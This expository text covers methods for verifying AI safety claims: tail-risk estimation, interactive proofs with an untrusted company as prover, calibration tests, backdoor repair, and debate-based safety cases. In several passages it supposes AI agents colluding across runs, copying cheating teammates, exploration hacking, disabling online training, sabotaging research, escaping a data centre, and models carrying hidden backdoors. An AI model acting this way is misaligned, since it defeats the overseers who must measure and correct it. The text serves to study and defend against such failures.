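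They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They therefore propose training a model so that its highest scores do follow a straight line. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn, however, that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

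Importance sampling estimates rare failures without assuming a tail shape. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, samples its replies to a given prompt, and weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose a harmful reply has probability 10⁻² under the unsafe version and 10⁻⁶ under the original. A thousand samples contain about ten such replies, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴, which gives an estimate of 10 · 10⁻⁴/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. But if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low.

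Any such method is easiest to check where failures are common enough to count directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever it used both, and limits its accuracy claims to that range.

### Whether runs are independent

The figure of 3 million clean runs is also based on the assumption that runs are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, an evaluator tested 1,000 agents that were meant to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to exchange messages and agree on what to do.

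If 1,000 independent agents all behave well, their failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. If they act as one group, the evaluator has only one clean observation, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 95% at the same confidence. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate also assumes that separate runs do not coordinate.

Behaviour can also spread between agents that work together. Suppose an agent cheats 2% of the time when it works alone, but copies any teammate it sees cheating. In a team of 200 such agents that at first decide independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will cheat, and the others may then copy it. Testing agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in such a team.

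The remedy is to sample whole teams. To show that fewer than 1% of 200-agent teams fail, an evaluator needs to test about 300 teams, or 60,000 agents, and see none of the teams fail. She must also make sure that no messages pass between teams. Records of their communication can reveal such messages, but they can't rule out a channel that nobody thought to record. If the company then connects all its agents into one large network, the evaluator has no sample of networks of that size.

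Agents that never communicate may still fail together if they are copies of one model. For example, if a court ruling makes a standard answer wrong, every copy may start giving that wrong answer on the same day. A million runs without failures in the month before the ruling provide only one month's evidence about such events, and adding to that evidence requires runs from more months.

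## Checking with the help of an untrusted prover

An overseer can rarely collect as many samples as these tests need. The company that built the system usually has far more data and computing power, but it has a stake in the result. Research on interactive proofs is about how much the overseer can learn from the company without trusting it. Here the company is the prover and the overseer is the verifier.

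### A filter for sale

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) introduces the subject with an offer like this one. A company offers the tax office a filter for difficult letters, which costs a million dollars and is right on 80% of letters. The office can check the 80% on fewer than a thousand labelled letters, but it would still not know opt, the lowest achievable error.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) that the problem disappears if some rule in the class is known to be almost perfect. The office then only has to measure the filter's error, which requires on the order of 1/ε² letters, however rich the class is. If opt is unknown, the office also needs evidence that no other rule does much better. A cryptographic proof that the company ran its training program correctly would not provide that evidence,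 because the company may have used skewed data or the training may have got stuck on a poor rule.

For simple classes, the company can supply what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss. Suppose the office only considers filters that forward every letter about a sum above some limit. The company points to two groups of letters, each 10% of the mail: difficult letters about sums below €200, and simple letters about sums above €500. A filter with a limit of €500 or less wrongly forwards the whole second group, and a filter with a higher limit fails to forward any of the first. Every such filter therefore errs on at least 10% of letters. The office can estimate the size of both groups from its own letters, so it does not have to trust the company.

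### PAC verification

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general task PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The verifier has some labelled samples of her own and exchanges messages with the prover. At the end she either outputs a rule or rejects. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Completeness: if the prover follows the protocol, she outputs a rule with error at most opt + ε.
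- Soundness: whatever the prover does, she either rejects or outputs a rule with error at most opt + ε. The prover may have unlimited computing power and know the distribution exactly.

Bun and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the distribution-free setting, soundness and completeness must both hold for every source of letters. In the distribution-specific setting, they only have to hold when the inputs follow one known distribution, such as a Gaussian. This is of little use to an overseer who cannot check the inputs, because soundness depends on them. In the testable setting, soundness must hold for every source, but completeness only for sources with the known input distribution. An honest company may then fail because its inputs don't follow that distribution, but a dishonest one can't exploit the mismatch.

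### One message from the prover

Bun and colleagues give a distribution-free protocol in which the prover sends a single message. The protocol uses each rule's error function, which takes a letter with its verdict and outputs 1 if the rule gets that letter wrong. The average of this function is the rule's error.

1. The company sends a rule f′ and a full description D′ of the distribution of letters and verdicts. An honest company sends the true distribution D and the best rule for it.
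2. The office computes the error of every rule in the class under D′, and rejects if any rule does better there than f′. This step uses no letters.
3. The office uses its own labelled letters to test whether D′ matches D in fooling distance for the error functions, with tolerance ε/2. It rejects if the test fails, and otherwise outputs f′.

If the test passes, every rule's real error is within ε/2 of its error under D′. The real error of f′ is therefore at most ε/2 above the lowest error under D′, and that lowest error is at most ε/2 above opt.

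Suppose the best filter errs on 5% of letters, and the company wants to sell the one that errs on 20%. If the company describes the letters honestly, the office finds the better filter in step 2. If it invents a description in which every filter errs on at least 20%, the better filter's error differs by at least 15 percentage points between the description and the real letters. With ε = 0.1, the test in step 3 detects this difference. False details that change no filter's error may pass the test, but they do no harm.

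We can build the test in step 3 from an ordinary identity test for the class by sorting letters by label and mixing real letters with described ones, much as for proper learners. This roughly doubles the number of letters and triples the tolerance.

The protocol reduces the number of letters needed but not the amount of computation. Checking every rule in step 2 may take far too long, and for 100 yes-or-no features a complete table of letters and verdicts has 2^101 entries. Bun and colleagues ignore how much work the prover does and how long the message is, though they note that many natural distributions have short descriptions.

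### Ten thousand intervals

The best-understood example is a filter that looks at one number, such as a sum of money, and forwards a letter if the number falls in one of k ranges. Learning the best such filter takes on the order of k/ε² letters, but the verifier needs only about √k/ε², as does an identity tester for this class. Ignoring constants, with k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the verifier needs 10,000 letters instead of a million. With ε = 0.01, it needs a million instead of 100 million.

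An earlier protocol, from *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026), shows where the saving comes from. The company, as prover, divides the scale into about k/ε cells, here 100,000, each with the same share of the mail. A filter with k ranges has 2k endpoints, and moving each endpoint to the edge of its cell changes the verdict on at most a fraction 2ε of letters. The office therefore only needs to know how many difficult and simple letters each cell contains. The company sends these counts, and the office checks them with an identity test, which takes about √k/ε^2.5 letters, here 32,000.

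Making the table takes far more letters than checking it. Mutreja and Shafer's honest prover uses on the order of k²/ε⁴ samples, which here is a trillion letters. The office uses about 30 times fewer letters than it would need to learn the distribution, while the company uses a million times more than learning would take. Bun and colleagues give no such figure because their protocol assumes the honest prover already knows the distribution.

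For filters that use n numerical features and forward any letter that falls in one of k rectangular regions, Bun and colleagues prove a bound of k^(6/7)·logⁿ(k), times a factor that depends on ε and n. With two features and k = 10,000, the logarithmic factor already more than offsets the reduction from k to k^(6/7).

### Limits on the saving

Mutreja and Shafer prove that a distribution-free verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples for every class of VC dimension d. The argument uses d equally common inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one case, the verdicts are fair coin tosses, so every rule errs half the time. In the other, one verdict, "simple" or "difficult", is slightly more likely for each input, so some rule errs on only a fraction ½ − ε. A dishonest company can behave in the second case exactly as an honest one would in the first. The office therefore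 has to detect the difference by itself, which it can't do until some inputs appear more than once, and that takes about √d letters.

In the testable setting, Bun and colleagues state the limit in terms of R_m, the Rademacher complexity on m points. If R_m exceeds 4ε under the known input distribution, and m is at least a constant times 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs on the order of √m samples. Filters with k ranges can fit any labels on k uniformly drawn points, so R_k is 1, and the limit is again of order √k for a fixed ε. In this case, knowing what the inputs should look like hardly reduces the number of samples the verifier needs.

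For some classes, the prover saves the verifier almost no samples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes for which a verifier who must output a rule from the class needs on the order of d samples, while learning takes only a logarithmic factor more. In their hard case, every letter is difficult, and each rule is wrong on exactly half of about d² possible letters. The best rule is the one that is wrong on the rarest letters, and the office has to find out for itself which those are. For halfspaces, the general identity test based on VC dimension takes about as many letters as learning, so the protocol saves no letters unless someone finds a better test.

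A prover can also label inputs that the verifier chooses but cannot label itself. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier mixes these with inputs whose labels it already knows. If the prover often lies about the labels, the verifier will probably catch it on one of the known inputs. When inputs are uniformly distributed, this lets the verifier check rules that are combinations of a few parities, a class that includes small decision trees, using only random labelled samples of its own. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extends such protocols to further classes, including rules that depend on only a few features.

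### Claims about a distribution

The company may also make claims about the letters themselves, such as how many different kinds exist. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) studies such claims when they depend only on how large the probabilities are, not on which outcomes have them. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) studies claims that a distribution is unusual. The table gives the approximate number of samples the verifier needs when there are a million possible outcomes. It ignores constant factors and, in the prover's column, logarithmic factors.

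| Claim | Verifier alone | With a prover |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution is uniform | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Its entropy, number of outcomes or distance from uniform has a stated value | 72,000 | 1,000 |
| It is far from uniform, not close to it | 72,000 | A constant number |
| Two unknown distributions are far apart, not equal | 10,000 | A constant number, with two provers |

A prover does not help with the first claim. The office knows what an honest company would reply if the letters were uniform, so it could write those replies itself and test without a prover. No such test works with far fewer than √N letters. For the second claim, a prover removes the need for most of the extra letters that tolerance requires, because the office can check a stated distance from uniform with about as many letters as an ordinary uniformity test uses. That is still far too many for 100 yes-or-no features.

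*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extends the bound of about √N/ε² samples to almost any property that a program could efficiently check from a full description of the distribution. Its four-message protocol is sound only if the prover cannot find two inputs on which a cryptographic hash function gives the same output. The verifier therefore does not have to trust the prover, but must assume that the prover's computing power is limited. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) gets below √N by letting the verifier name two outcomes and receive a draw restricted to those two. The resources the verifier needs then grow only with a power of log N.

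The third claim is much easier to check. In a simple protocol, the office secretly tosses a coin in each round to decide whether to send the company a real letter or a uniformly drawn one, and the company has to guess which it received. A company that knows the distribution can be right 75% of the time if the distance from uniform is 0.5, but nobody can be right more than 52.5% of the time if the distance is 0.05. A hundred rounds, using about 50 real letters, are enough to tell these cases apart, however many kinds of letter are possible. Canonne and colleagues also prove that the office can learn almost nothing else about the company's data from such a check.

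The same method works with last month's letters in place of uniform ones. An AI system that reads all the mail could convince an overseer that the mail has changed, even if she does not trust the system. But if the system fails to tell the months apart, she learns little, because it may be failing on purpose. So an untrusted prover makes it easy to refute the assumption that inputs have stayed the same, but not to confirm it.

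### Certificates for other people's data

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes how a company can publish a rule with a certificate that any user can check on her own data, without contacting the company. The method covers statistical-query algorithms, which use data only by querying averages. In gradient descent, for example, each step queries the average slope at the point the previous step reached. Because each query depends on earlier answers, a learner that reuses its data can overfit, and answering k such queries to within τ takes about √k/τ² samples.

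The certificate lists the answers, so a user who reads it can work out all k questions before she looks at her own data. Hoeffding's bound then covers all the questions at once, and the number of samples she needs grows only with log k. For 10,000 questions about quantities between 0 and 1, she needs about 2,600 samples to check every answer to within 0.05 at 95% confidence.

If the answers are accurate for this year's letters, the algorithm could have produced the same rule from those letters, so any guarantee the algorithm has applies to them. This holds even if the company trained on last year's letters and nobody knows how the mail has changed. Unlike testable learning with distribution shift, this check needs new labels, but it does not need λ to be small. If the mail has changed, the check may fail even though the rule still works.

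The user also has to repeat all of the algorithm's computation except the data collection. For a large language model, that would be as impractical as training it. Ngo and Kim prove that, for a broad class of such protocols, verifying that a rule is nearly the best in a class of VC dimension d can take 2^Ω(√d) queries. For d = 10,000, that is about 2^100, ignoring constants.

### What the overseer still has to assume

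With PAC verification, the overseer does not need to trust the company, and in the distribution-free setting she does not need to know the input distribution either. She still needs i.i.d. samples from the distribution on which she will use the rule. The company must also not know which letters she holds when it sends its description, because it could then invent a description that fits those letters and little else. Canonne and colleagues consider it unrealistic for every buyer to have √N samples of a seller's data, and suggest that a seller could commit in advance to a very small trusted sample.

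The verdicts must be correct too, because a filter that copies the expert's mistakes passes the check. The class of rules must also be small. For a class with a VC dimension of a trillion, the lower bound at ε = 0.01 would be about 10 billion labelled samples.

An overseer can estimate how often a system errs without a prover, by auditing 300 random outputs. A prover is useful when a company claims that its monitor misses 20% of bad outputs but that no monitor of the same kind could miss fewer. Prover-estimator debate raises a similar issue, because the overseer needs to know that the estimator has no reply much better than the one it gave. A certificate of loss would be suitable evidence for such claims, but known certificates cover thresholds and similar rules, not neural networks.

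*Refereed Learning* (2025) is closer to debate, because it uses two competing provers, one of them honest. With their help, a verifier can choose a model nearly as good as the better of two while looking up only one correct answer. With one prover, the verifier would have to look up almost all the correct answers.

A simple version works by halving. Two companies disagree about how many of a million archived letters a filter gets wrong. Each states the number for both halves of the archive, and they must disagree about at least one half. The office picks a half they disagree about and repeats the question. After 20 halvings, the companies disagree about one letter, and the expert reads it to find out which company lied. As in debate, a liar may steer the dispute towards a letter the expert will misjudge.

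## What to do when an assumption cannot be tested

An overseer often cannot test assumptions like "one of these two competing companies is honest." She may be able to settle for a weaker guarantee or switch to a method that assumes less. Otherwise she can try to limit the damage a false assumption would do.

### Passing a fixed set of tests

The tax office wants to know the probability that each answer its model writes is wrong. It cannot check a forecast of that probability directly, because it sees only one outcome per letter. As the hidden list shows, it cannot even tell from samples whether the outcomes are random.

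*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a weaker goal. It pairs a randomly drawn letter with either the real outcome ("right" or "wrong") or an invented one, decided by a coin weighted according to the forecast. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if every test in a chosen class outputs 1 with nearly the same probability on real and invented pairs, meaning that the fooling distance between them is at most a tolerance ε.

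For example, one test might output 1 if the letter mentions a pension and the answer is wrong. If 20% of letters mention a pension and ε = 0.01, forecasts that pass this test are on average within five percentage points of the true error rate on pension letters.

The office can reach this goal however the errors arise, given enough labelled letters. It starts with any forecasts, say 5% for every letter, and looks for a test that distinguishes real pairs from invented ones. If the model gets 15% of pension letters wrong, the pension test distinguishes them, and the office raises its forecasts for those letters. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between the forecasts and the true probabilities by an amount of order ε². That difference cannot fall below zero, so on the order of 1/ε² corrections are enough.

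The required size of the forecasting program depends on what the tests may use. If they use only the letter, the outcome and the forecast, the program has to be about 1/ε² times as large as the tests. If they may also query the program about other letters, the known construction is far larger. Dwork and colleagues show that much of this increase is unavoidable if a standard conjecture about counting groups of connected points in networks is true. They conclude that auditors should be able to query a program, because this may allow much stronger tests than seeing only its past forecasts.

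A forecast can meet the weaker goal and still be wrong. Suppose the model is certain to get half the letters wrong and the other half right, but no efficient procedure can determine which half a letter belongs to. A forecast of 50% for every letter then passes every efficient test, even though the true probability for each letter is either 0% or 100%.

### Forecasts that people can act on

Forecasts are calibrated if the event happens for 30% of the letters with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. The usual measure of miscalibration is the average gap between the forecast and the true frequency at that forecast. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, explain that a small gap guarantees good decisions, but we often cannot tell from a sample whether the gap is small. If no two forecasts are identical, each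 has only one outcome, and the hidden list applies again.

Another measure is the distance between the forecasts and the nearest calibrated ones. We can estimate this distance from data, but a small value does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose 75% of letters are difficult, so that a forecast of 75% for every letter is perfectly calibrated. If a program instead forecasts 74.9% for every difficult letter and 75.1% for every simple one, its forecasts are within 0.1 percentage points of calibrated ones. But an office that sends letters to the specialist when the forecast is 75% or higher will send all the simple letters and none of the difficult ones.

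Rossellini and colleagues therefore compare forecasts with outcomes over whole ranges. For each range, they take the difference between the predicted and actual numbers of difficult letters, as a share of all letters. The largest such difference is the cutoff calibration error. In the example, difficult letters make up 75% of the mail, and all of them have forecasts below 75%. The forecasts in that range predict difficult letters amounting to only 56% of the mail, so the error is about 19 percentage points. An estimate of this error from T letters is off by an amount of order 1/√T. A small cutoff calibration error guarantees that a cut-off on the forecasts works nearly as well as one on any rescaled version that keeps or reverses their order. A different kind of rule, such as forwarding only letters with forecasts between 20% and 50%, could still do much better.

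Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, also cover the stranger rules. They prove that no testable measure can cover them if people act on forecasts exactly as given. They therefore ask people to round each forecast to a coarse grid first, which puts many letters at each value. The office can choose to round, so nobody has to test whether people do. For an estimation error of 0.01, the new measure takes about 10,000 letters, while older measures based on rounding take about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure meant to be both testable and useful for decisions.

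Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A forecast of 75% for every letter would pass all of these tests without helping the office choose which letters to forward.

### Correcting mistakes during use

The office cannot test today whether next year's letters will resemble this year's, but it can use a method that works even if they don't. Suppose it considers 1,000 keywords, one of which gives the right verdict on every letter, including future ones. For each new letter, the office follows the majority of the keywords that have not yet been wrong, and the expert then gives the correct verdict. Whenever the majority is wrong, the office eliminates at least half of the remaining keywords. It therefore makes at most nine mistakes, whichever letters arrive and in whatever order. If the expert gives her verdicts in batches of 100 letters, the office may make up to 100 mistakes before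 each round of eliminations, and the limit rises to 900.

Even without a perfect rule, more general methods can limit regret, the amount by which a method does worse than the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over T decisions, regret grows only in proportion to √T, so the average regret per decision shrinks as T grows.

Buhl and colleagues rely on such a bound for online training in their debate safety case. Let c be the largest loss a single decision can cause and k the number of decisions before the company retrains the system. They adopt Paul Christiano's 2021 condition that a setting is low-stakes if c·k is small compared with everything at stake. With perfect feedback, the system's total loss exceeds an aligned system's by at most order c·k·√T. If debate leaves a fraction ε′ of decisions wrong, the bound grows by c·ε′·T.

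With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, and ignoring constants, the first term is larger until about 100 million decisions. After that the second term is larger, and the average loss the bound allows never falls below 1% of c, however long training continues.

Online training therefore replaces an assumption about future inputs with the requirements that feedback be right almost every time and that training respond to it. Exploration hacking could prevent that response. UK AISI also notes that the bound covers only average performance, so individual errors can still occur. If one action could let the system escape from its data centre, c might be as large as everything at stake, and the bound would be useless.

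### Repairing a model without finding the fault

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The seller has hidden a backdoor that makes any return look honest if the address is spelled a certain way. Under cryptographic assumptions, such a backdoor may be impossible to detect efficiently. They compare their remedy to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

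The remedy extends the self-correction of linear functions, which queries a function at random strings instead of the one of interest. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of n numerical features, such as a tax bill that adds up fixed percentages of several kinds of income. The office wants the output at an input x\*, which the attacker may have chosen. It draws two random points on a straight line with x\*, each uniformly distributed on its own over all permitted inputs. The model is accurate at nearly all inputs, so it is probably accurate at both points, and because the correct output is linear, those two outputs determine the one at x\*. The office repeats this several times and takes the median result.

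Asking the model about inputs close to x\* would not work, because the attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

The repair needs no labelled samples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of samples at least proportional to n. However, the repair magnifies small errors. When x\* is at the centre of a ball in 100 dimensions, the two random points are typically only about 1% of the radius apart, because nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface. Extending the line back to the centre then multiplies their errors by about 100. In the basic theorem, an answer within €100 requires a model accurate to within five cents on nearly all inputs.

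A second method covers yes-or-no features. It applies when the correct labels are close to a function whose nonzero weights, in the sum used to analyse the linearity test, are all large, as they are for shallow decision trees. Any accurate model must then give noticeable weight to the same terms, whatever else the attacker has done to it. The office queries the suspect model to find those terms and estimates their weights from its own labelled letters, so the repaired function hardly depends on the attacker's choices.

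Both methods need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the office can certify with a modest number of labelled samples. They also need a known input distribution, here the uniform one, and correct labels with the right structure. Goldwasser and colleagues treat these as assumptions about the world, which the attacker cannot influence. A few samples may be enough to test some of them, for example with Kong and Valiant's estimate of how much of the variation in the labels a linear rule explains. With these methods, the overseer no longer has to assume that the model contains no backdoor, but they suit few of the tasks people give language models.

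### Getting more from a few expert labels

Better access can also make an assumption testable. The office might label a random sample of this year's letters, query the model or examine its internals. Expert labeling is often the most expensive of these, so many evaluators use a language model as an additional judge.

Suppose the expert labels 500 randomly chosen answers and finds 50 wrong. She estimates an error rate of 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. An AI judge labels the same 500 answers and 10,000 others. Among the 500, it flags 45 of the 50 wrong answers and 9 of the 450 right ones, 54 in all. Among the 10,000, it flags 1,130, or 11.3%.

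Prediction-powered inference uses the 500 answers to correct the judge's rate on the 10,000. On the 500, the judge flagged 0.8 percentage points too many, so the corrected estimate is 11.3% − 0.8% = 10.5%. Its variance, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, state it, is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − b²)/m.

Here p is the share of answers the judge flags, n = 10,000 and m = 500. D is the rate at which the judge and the expert disagree (2.8%), and b is the judge's average bias (0.8 points). The margin is about 1.6 points. With expert labels alone, the office would have needed nearly 1,400 for the same precision.

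The estimate is unbiased, whatever errors the judge makes, if the office draws the expert's 500 answers at random from the same pool. If the expert labelled only the easy answers, the correction would not apply to the rest.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose the judge flags 45 of the 450 right answers instead of 9. It is still right on 90% of answers, but the margin grows to 2.8 points, slightly more than with expert labels alone. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight, here about 0.46, and reduces the margin to 2.1 points. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that even this refinement needs some correlation between the judge and the expert. By its rule of thumb, the correlation must be at least 0.21 when there are 50 expert labels and 0.06 when there are 500.

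In practice, adding AI judgements to human labels can bring only a small gain. In *The RAT* (2026), adding 5,000 AI judgements to 200 human labels narrowed an interval only from 0.094 to 0.080, because the judge raised many false alarms. About 75 more human labels would have narrowed it by the same amount.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

Suppose the expert skipped 5% of the answers in a very large audit because they were too technical for her. Of the answers she labeled, 2% were wrong. If every skipped answer is right, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%. If every skipped answer is wrong, it is 1.9% + 5% = 6.9%. The data limit the error rate to this range but cannot show where in it the rate lies, which statisticians call partial identification. A larger audit would not narrow the range if the expert kept skipping 5% of the answers.

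Assuming that the skipped answers resemble the others gives an estimated error rate of 2%, but she may have skipped them because they were harder. A sensitivity analysis shows how far this assumption could fail before the conclusion changes. If skipped answers are wrong r times as often as the others, the overall error rate is 1.9% + r·0.1%. An office that tolerates a 3% error rate can accept any r up to 11, the point at which 22% of the skipped answers are wrong. People who know the subject can then discuss whether a rate that high is plausible.

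The calculation also shows that more labels would help most on the skipped answers. If a specialist checks 60 of them at random and finds none wrong, then at 95% confidence, at most about 5% of all skipped answers are wrong. This lowers the top of the range from 6.9% to 2.1%.

The same approach works for an AI judge whose accuracy on new letters is uncertain. If the judge flags a share p of all answers, a fraction s of the wrong ones and a fraction f of the right ones, the true error rate is (p − f)/(s − f). If it flags 5% of answers, and the office assumes only that s is between 80% and 95% and f between 1% and 3%, the error rate is between 2.2% and 5.1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates s and f from a small set of human labels and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates in a formal test. This is safer than guessing the two rates, but the human labels must be representative of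 the new letters.

A range can be too wide to support any decision. If nobody can check any of the answers and the overseer assumes nothing about them, the range is 0% to 100%.

### Declining to answer and limiting the stakes

A system can also abstain when an assumption fails, as prover-estimator debate does when an argument is not ρ-stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider abstaining necessary because their protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are fragile. An honest prover can avoid an abstention by finding just one ρ-stable way to break up the question.

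Abstaining can make an error bound less informative. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to at most 1% of all questions. If it answers 90% of them, at most 1.1% of its answers are wrong, but if it answers only 5%, up to 20% of its answers may be wrong. UK AISI says abstaining also removes the hardest cases from training. It lists as an open problem whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still keep its regret bounded.

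If the overseer needs an answer anyway, she can state the untested assumption in a safety case and limit what depends on it. Buhl and colleagues' notation includes "defeaters", claims that would undermine a piece of evidence if true. For example, online training may make the system more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than the experts estimated. With this defeater written down, the company knows to repeat the estimate as the system improves.

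They also propose an extra check on each finished research paper. A version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate adds little if the same argument misleads the judge every time.

### Hidden harms and shared failures

These substitutes give weaker guarantees, which may miss the harm that matters. A model's forecasts can pass every test in a class while the model treats a group of people badly, if none of those tests checks that group. An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors occur. If an AI agent carries out 100 runs of 2,000 actions each and errs on 5% of all actions, its 10,000 errors could include every action in five of the runs.

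The overseer can partly answer this objection by choosing the tests and the unit of measurement with the harm in mind. If the danger is sabotage of a single run, she should bound the share of sabotaged runs. Measuring that share takes many more actions than measuring the average error rate. She can still miss a kind of harm she did not think of.

Several untested assumptions may also fail together. Buhl and colleagues hope that independent arguments can add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws. But they warn that the model that imitates the judges might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters, and that the agent might disable online training. One hidden aim could therefore break the assumptions about exploration, judges and retraining at once.

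An overseer can put an upper limit on the risk without knowing how the failures are related. If a case needs five assumptions and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%. If two safeguards back each other up and each has a 5% chance of failing, she should assume the chance that both fail could be as high as 5%, unless she has evidence that they fail independently.

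### A decision procedure for one assumption

Debate assumes that the estimator plays close to its best reply. An overseer could deal with this assumption as follows in the earlier example, where ρ = 4, d = 3, the prover's average payoff is 0.99/256 and η is 0.01/256.

1. Work out how much the guarantee needs. If a better reply could lower the prover's payoff by at most α, the prover's error rate is at most 2% + 256·α. Each 0.01/256 of α therefore adds one percentage point.
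2. Look for a test that could certify the assumption. Freezing the prover and training the estimator further can refute a small α but cannot certify it.
3. Try to measure the result directly. On questions with known answers, the overseer can count the prover's errors and does not need α. Debate is meant for other questions, so she continues.
4. Ask for less. She can claim only that a stated amount of further training finds no better reply. Experiments can support this claim, but it does not cover strategies that the model deliberately avoids.
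5. Look for better access. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many replies from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate what more exploration would gain. A large gain would refute the assumption, but a small one may only mean that the trusted model is too weak.
6. Calculate the damage if the assumption fails. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run and sabotage takes 500 bad ones, a quarter of the total. If the errors are concentrated, the share of sabotaged runs can be up to four times the error rate. Even with α = 0, that is 8% of runs, and each 0.01/256 of α adds four percentage points.
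7. If that is too much, limit the stakes. If the company resets the data centre after 400 actions, an agent that errs every time still cannot take 500 bad actions in one run. Protection against this kind of sabotage then no longer depends on how well the estimator plays. The agent gets less research done per run, and the company still has to defend the experts' figure of 500 and the assumption that runs do not coordinate.
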